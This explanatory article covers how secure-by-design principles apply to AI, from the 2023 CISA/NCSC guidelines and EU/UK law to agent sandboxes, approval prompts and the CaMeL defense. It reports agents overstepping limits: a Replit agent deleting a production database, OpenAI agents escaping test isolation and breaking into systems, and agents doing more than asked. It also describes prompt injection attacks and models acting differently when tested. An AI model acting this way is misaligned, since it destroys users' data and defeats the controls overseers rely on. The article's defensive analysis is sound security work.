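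### The 2023 guidelines for AI

In November 2023, CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), with 21 partner agencies, applied the same three principles to AI in *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The guidelines cover machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to them. The agencies hold the provider of an AI component responsible for the security of users further down the supply chain, who usually can't see or assess the risks. Providers should "implement the most secure option as default" wherever there are settings. They should also explain any risks they can't remove and advise users how to stay safe.

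At the design stage, the provider writes a threat model that includes attacks specific to AI, such as prompt injection and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from. The provider also considers whether the task needs AI, and whether a simpler model would be easier to understand and check. It scans models from other companies and isolates them in a sandbox, because loading a malicious model file can let an attacker run code on the computer. If the AI can trigger actions, such as changing files, the provider limits what it may do. The agencies also ask providers to "integrate the most secure settings into the system by default", apply least privilege, and have users opt in to riskier capabilities after reading an explanation.

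Much of the advice on development would suit any software project, such as checking suppliers, tracking valuable assets, and recording shortcuts that will need repair later. For AI, the assets include training data, models and prompts. The provider documents where they came from, what they are for and how they might fail. It also protects its logs, since people's conversations with a model may contain confidential information.

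Once a model is deployed, an attacker who can't steal its weights may still be able to reconstruct it, or some of its training data, by sending it many questions. Ordinary access controls don't prevent this, so providers should watch for suspicious queries as well as protect the files. They should also test the system's security before release and publish cryptographic hashes, short codes that show whether anyone has altered a model. Ideally, the safest setting is "integrated into the system as the only option". If customers need a choice, the default should be "broadly secure against common threats".

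Once the system is in operation, the provider should monitor its inputs and outputs for attacks and gradual changes in behavior, and include "automated updates by default in every product". Automatic updating is harder for AI than for a web browser, because a new model may handle a customer's tasks differently and disrupt safeguards that worked with the old one. NCSC and CISA therefore ask providers to treat major updates like new versions, and to offer previews and numbered versions of online services. A customer who stays on an old version gets predictable behavior but may also keep that version's flaws.

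The guidelines are advisory and cover security, not tests for safety or fairness. A chatbot could meet all the recommendations and still give dangerous medical advice to an honest user. Security and safety overlap somewhat, because the agencies also want providers to prevent malicious use of their systems.

### CISA's program since 2025

CISA soon lost the people who had led its secure by design work. Cable left in January 2025, and senior advisers Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek announced their departures on April 21. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) linked their exit to wider government cuts. The agency said it remained committed to the principles but that its approach would "evolve". One person familiar with the project told Cybersecurity Dive that CISA might renew the pledge but give it so few resources that it would effectively end.

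According to MeriTalk, Lord and Zabierek moved to the Institute for Security and Technology. On November 9, 2026, they launched their own nonprofit, the Software Safety Institute. *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026) responds to AI tools that find old flaws and develop ways to exploit them. Much of the advice to operators, the organizations that run the software, is to install updates faster, follow hardening guides and defend themselves with AI. Zabierek and Lord write that "none of that is wrong", but that it can't keep pace, because operators have to work ever harder to make up for defects they didn't create.

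The argument is strongest for new software. For software already in use, a repair still has to reach every installation. One lesson from Android is that older code has fewer flaws per line, but AI may make this less reassuring. If AI makes the remaining flaws easier to find, old code becomes more dangerous until its makers repair it. Operators would then have more patches to install for some years, even if every maker changed its practices at once. Makers can take over part of that work by installing updates automatically.

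The institute plans to measure the state of software security, which could provide some of the independent evidence the pledge lacks. The institute has also urged NIST, the US standards agency, to make software makers responsible for the quality of public records of flaws in their products.

CISA still had its list of signers online in July 2026, but it has been less visible in AI policy. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported on November 2 that public discussions of the new task force had left CISA out. Experts warned that without the agency, the task force could have trouble working with companies that run critical infrastructure such as power and water. CISA may have a role that hasn't been made public.

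### Binding rules and standards

European governments have turned some of the same ideas into law, and others into standards that an assessor can check:

| Measure | Main requirement | Force | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Safe default configuration, among other duties | Law, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover | Reporting duties began on September 11, 2026; most others begin on December 11, 2027 |
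| UK product security rules | No universal default passwords on connected consumer products | Law, with fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue | In force since April 29, 2024 |
| UK AI security code | Thirteen principles for securing AI systems | Voluntary | Published on January 31, 2025 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security requirements for AI, based on the UK code | Voluntary standard | Announced in January 2026 |

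The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to making secure by default a general legal duty. Software and devices sold in the EU will have to arrive in a secure configuration and let the user restore it, unless the maker and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. The maker's own risk assessment determines how the security requirements apply, and most makers may assess their own compliance, so the law shares some of the pledge's weaknesses. But unlike CISA, the authorities enforcing the act can demand the maker's records, order a product off the market and impose fines.

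The duty to ship products with secure default settings doesn't apply yet. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) covers the duty that began in September 2026, which requires makers to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Makers must give a first warning within 24 hours, and the reporting duty includes products already on the market. The act generally leaves out services that people use only through a website, so it will cover an AI app on a phone more clearly than a chatbot in a browser.

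The British password rule is much narrower and easier to check. Each device must have its own password or let the user set one, and makers can't number the passwords in sequence. A router that comes with the password "admin" is therefore illegal to sell to British consumers. An inspector can buy two routers and compare their passwords. A router with a unique password may still comply even if it runs carelessly written code. Makers must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will supply security updates.

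Britain began with a voluntary code for AI. The code follows the stages of a system's life, much as the 2023 guidelines do, but adds a fifth stage, the safe disposal of models and data when the system is retired. ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on the code in 2025 and then based the European standard on it too. None of the three is law, but a buyer can require the standard in a contract and ask for proof that the supplier meets it.

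For software in general, the Center for Internet Security's *Secure by Design v1.1 A Guide to Assessing Software Security Practices* (2026), written with the industry association SAFECode, sets out the activities makers should carry out and the evidence they should keep. It is the basis for a separate ETSI standard on software security.

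## How the principles work out in AI tools and agents

Much AI software is ordinary network software, so its default settings matter as much as those of a router or web server. The best-measured example is Ollama, a popular program for running AI models on one's own machine. With its normal installer, Ollama accepts requests only from programs on the same computer. Many people instead install it through Docker, a system for running ready-made software packages. The standard Docker instructions set Ollama to listen on all of the machine's network connections, which can expose it to the internet. Its interface has no built-in login, so anyone who reaches it can use the owner's computing power and copy or delete models.

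Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned every public IPv4 address once a day from February 14, 2025 to February 13, 2026. They counted an address if it gave a valid Ollama reply on the program's default port, and requested only its version and model list. They found 152,137 addresses over the 362 days with data. The daily count rose from 10,473 to 16,059, with a peak of 16,821 in April 2025 and a dip to about 11,500 in July.

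The daily count is a better guide to the size of the problem than the yearly total, which counts a machine again each time its address changes. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day. The scan missed machines on other ports or on the newer IPv6 network, and some of the addresses it found may be decoys for studying attackers.

Few owners upgraded the software they had exposed. For each of five security fixes, Xu and colleagues identified the addresses running an older version and checked them again on the last day of the scan. Between 0.43 and 2.9 percent had upgraded in place, while 30 to 65 percent had disappeared. Even if the highest rates of upgrading and disappearance were for the same fix, only about 8 percent of the remaining addresses would have upgraded (2.9 ÷ 35). The share of copies without one of the fixes still fell from 55 to 24 percent in seven months, but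 mainly because old addresses vanished and new ones arrived with newer versions, rather than because owners patched.

The study can't show how much of the exposure the defaults caused, because the scan didn't record how anyone had installed the program. An owner may have followed the Docker instructions, copied a tutorial that opens the normal installation to the network, or exposed Ollama on purpose. A login that was on by default would help in all three cases. Ollama's only protection of its own is the local-only setting, whereas Windows Server 2003 had several barriers against attackers. Xu and colleagues also want hosting companies to warn their customers, since ten companies accounted for about 47 percent of the observations.

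### Servers that give agents their tools

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or calling online services. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. Its designers mainly had in mind servers on the user's own computer, where the operating system controls access. For servers on the internet, the protocol supports OAuth, a standard way to log in and grant limited access, but does not require it.

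Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, found 640 MCP servers on the internet in July 2026 and tested 414 of them. Of those tested, 380 (91.8 percent) lacked OAuth. They aren't necessarily all vulnerable, since some required an access token or key instead, and a server that only looks up train times may need no login. In the only scan where Padilla counted them, servers that let anyone use their tools without credentials made up 106 of 464, or 23 percent.

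The 414 servers also do not include some that rejected the test requests immediately, and these are probably better protected. But even if all 226 untested servers had used OAuth, 59 percent of the 640 would still have lacked it. Padilla's most serious finding is that 687 tools appeared, judging by their names and descriptions, to let any caller run commands on the server.

Padilla attributes the missing logins to the developer tools, because the quickest way to set up an internet server with them leaves out the login. Padilla proposes turning OAuth on unless the developer deliberately turns it off, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Padilla worked alone, with no second reviewer to verify the flaws, so the findings need replication.

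### What agents may do without asking

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the user's request, chooses a tool, reads the result and chooses again until the task is finished. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-source agents and found that all of them put trusted and untrusted text into the same stream for the model to read. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone plants text in material the model reads and the model follows it as if the user had written it. A hotel's web page could contain a hidden instruction to send the visitor's files to a stranger. The weakness resembles a buffer overrun, in which a computer runs an attacker's data as instructions.

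Makers limit the harm mainly with sandboxes and runtime approval. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files, networks and other programs a program can reach. Runtime approval prompts the user to allow or refuse an agent's action before it happens. Written rules such as "never delete files" offer weaker protection because only the model enforces them, and text that it reads later can override them. Pirch and colleagues concluded that running these agents securely takes detailed knowledge and careful configuration, so users still need a hardening guide.

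Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, compared 21 agent products as of April 2026, mainly from public documentation. They found runtime approval in 15 products and adjustable limits on tools, files or networks in 16. The products started from very different positions:

| Default | What the agent may do at first | Examples |
|---|---|---|
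| Open | Act without a sandbox | Aider |
| Partial | Take common actions, but ask before riskier ones | Claude Code, Cursor |
| Closed | Work only within narrow limits until the user widens them | Codex, Gemini CLI, Copilot CLI |
| Tiered | Follow stricter rules in some parts of the system than in others | OpenClaw, Amazon Bedrock |

Makers change these settings often, so the table may not describe current versions. Wang and colleagues also list Cursor's Auto-Run and Copilot CLI's "YOLO mode" as open defaults, but these modes skip approval and differ from the starting settings the same study gives for both products. The closed defaults are closest to the 2023 AI guidelines, which recommended that users opt in to risky capabilities.

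A sandbox helps only if its limits suit the task. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database, which stores the live data a business uses. Wang and colleagues trace the incident to a sandbox that let the agent change live data during development work.

People stop reading runtime approval prompts when there are too many, as they did with the prompts in Windows Vista. In Claude Code, one request to reorganize part of a program can produce dozens. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. This habit, known as approval fatigue, was part of the reason for Claude Code's Auto Mode.

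Many prompts are also hard to judge. A prompt may show the name of a setup script but not the commands inside it, so the user approves whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports the agent's actions went through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some overlap. These counts don't show that automatic approval makes incidents more likely, because nobody knows what share of all sessions use it.

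*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be supervising the task as a whole instead of judging each step. That can work for edits they can undo, but interrupting the agent can't take back a confidential file it has already sent.

Permissions also tend to widen as people work. Many prompts offer an "always allow" button, and each click removes a future check. Wang and colleagues found that only two products, Cursor and OpenClaw, had good support for narrowing permissions again, so an agent that starts with restrictive permissions can end up with broad ones. A better way to reduce prompts is to let the agent act freely inside a sandbox and ask only when it needs to go outside. According to Anthropic, this cut prompts in Claude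 Code by 84 percent.

Few people seem to turn on the sandbox when it is optional. For *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 104 configuration files for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, that people had published on the code-sharing site GitHub. After removing duplicates, they could read 82. None of these turned on the sandbox and 3 restricted the commands the agent could run, while 51 required a login to reach the agent.

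Published files are not a random sample of installations. Many were templates, and an owner may isolate an agent in ways the file doesn't show, such as by running it on a separate computer. The 36 backups of users' own settings are better evidence. None of them enabled the sandbox, but even if they were a random sample, the true rate could be nearly 10 percent. 29 of the 36 required a login, so most of these users had at least one protection. The files don't show whether the users chose the login or a setup program added it.

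### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Sandboxes and approval limit the harm after planted text has misled an agent. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, prevents such text from adding actions in the first place. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It divides the work between two AI models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of an agent that must find Bob's email address in a group chat and send him the time of a meeting:

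1. The "privileged" model reads the user's request but not the chat. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python: read the chat, extract the address, send the message.
2. The interpreter carries out the plan and fetches the chat.
3. The "quarantined" model reads the chat and returns an email address. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a label that records where it came from and who may read it. Before it sends the message, it checks the label against a security policy and allows or refuses the action.

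CaMeL's central guarantee is that the user's request and other trusted information determine every sequence of actions open to the agent. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan the interpreter follows, but can't create a new branch. If an attacker plants an instruction in the chat to forward everybody's messages, the quarantined model may return a wrong address, but it can't add a forwarding step.

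The guarantee doesn't make the data correct. If the address were wrong, the planned message would go to a stranger unless a policy stopped it. A policy could block all addresses taken from a chat, but then the agent couldn't do what the user asked. It could instead require the user to confirm each address, but that would bring back runtime approval and the fatigue it causes.

In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks with its guarantee in force, compared with 84 percent for an agent without the defense. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the design makes some tasks impossible, such as "do what this email asks", because untrusted material specifies the steps. The privileged model can't plan those steps without reading the email.

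The guarantee also does not carry over when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system in which every agent used CaMeL, but planted text could still change what one of them did. One agent had passed untrusted text to another as part of a request, and the second agent treated the whole request as trusted. To fix this, the researchers sent instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0 percent with the separate channels. An attacker who knows about the gap can target it, so the 0.2 percent rate is less reassuring than it looks. Agents completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

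Copying only part of CaMeL's design may not work at all. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified control that took its rules from the user's request, as CaMeL does, but left out the interpreter and the quarantined model. The control did not measurably reduce successful attacks on agents that run commands. This result doesn't show how well the full design would work in the same setting.

Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. Their version can enforce rules about order, such as requiring someone's approval before the agent isolates a computer from the network. If the plan breaks a rule, the checker returns an example of the violation so the privileged model can repair the plan. The check simplifies loops, so it rejects some safe plans. As of April 2026, none of the 21 products that Wang and colleagues studied offered the kind of trust labels CaMeL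 relies on, so the strongest protection by design was still largely confined to research.

### From security to behavior

People disagree more about whether the two principles can also cover how a model behaves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that makers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce limits outside it. A rule against sending files to unknown servers would then block an attempt whether it resulted from planted text, a mistake or the model's own objectives. These limits aren't meant to remove deception from the model itself.

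Such limits must be complete, and often they aren't. Claude Code once required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers but, through an oversight, not for one that could leak a programmer's secret keys. In 2026, OpenAI agents in internal tests bypassed their isolation through shared infrastructure and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside limits also don't prevent harm done by permitted means. Several practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the allowed folder but did more than anyone had asked.

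To prevent harms such as deception, AI developers depend heavily on training, and a trained disposition is harder to check than a setting. An inspector can see whether a sandbox is on, and it stays on until somebody changes it. Nobody can yet examine a model's weights and confirm that it will never deceive a user, so testers have to try many situations and count the failures.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, the highest failure rate consistent with seeing no failures at 95 percent confidence. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the model could still fail once in 1,000 actions. This estimate assumes the tests resemble real use, but attackers look for situations the tests missed, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

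Knowing how a system is designed can make up for a small number of tests. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran one known type of attack five times against agents protected by CaMeL, and it failed each time. Five failed attacks alone are compatible with a success rate of up to 45 percent, but the result is convincing because the planted text never reached the model that wrote the database agent's plan.

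The contrast between settings and dispositions isn't absolute. Testers sample ordinary software too, and a setting may not work as labeled. Training can also improve security. Of the three defenses in one part of the *INFUSE* tests, only a model trained to resist planted instructions helped measurably. But while no known training method eliminates deception by models, programmers can often remove a whole class of vulnerabilities by changing the design, as Android's developers largely did in new code by adopting Rust.

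The principle that makers are responsible for security applies more easily to AI models. The maker chooses how a model is trained, and most users can do little to change the result, so it is reasonable to expect the maker to test the model and publish the failures. But testing and disclosure don't justify calling the model's behavior secure by design, because buyers could think the phrase promises more than tests can show.

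Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes building AI that has no goals of its own instead of training agents to behave. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit for "safe-by-design" AI, and published *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* with colleagues. The paper describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions, with an estimate of its uncertainty. The system could also guard an agent by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, so that software could block the action if the risk was too high.

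This is closer to secure by design than behavioral training is, because it aims to remove the pursuit of goals, a cause of dangerous behavior. A common objection is that people could easily put the goals back. Pirch and colleagues adopt the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and anyone with access to a good predictor could put it in such a loop. The writer Gwern Branwen argued against similar ideas on economic grounds in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), saying that companies will build systems that act because they are more useful than systems that only advise.

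Using Scientist AI as a guard partly answers the economic objection, since people could keep their agents. But the guard would also be a trained model. Wang and colleagues argue that when one language model monitors another, the text that misleads the first may also mislead the second. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in one task out of 1,000, and the guard misses one harmful action in 1,000 during tests. If these errors are independent, one task in a million ends in harm. If the same inputs cause both, the rate could be close to one in 1,000, about the same as with no guard. A guard with a different design and training might share fewer of the agent's errors, but developers would have to test the two together to find out.
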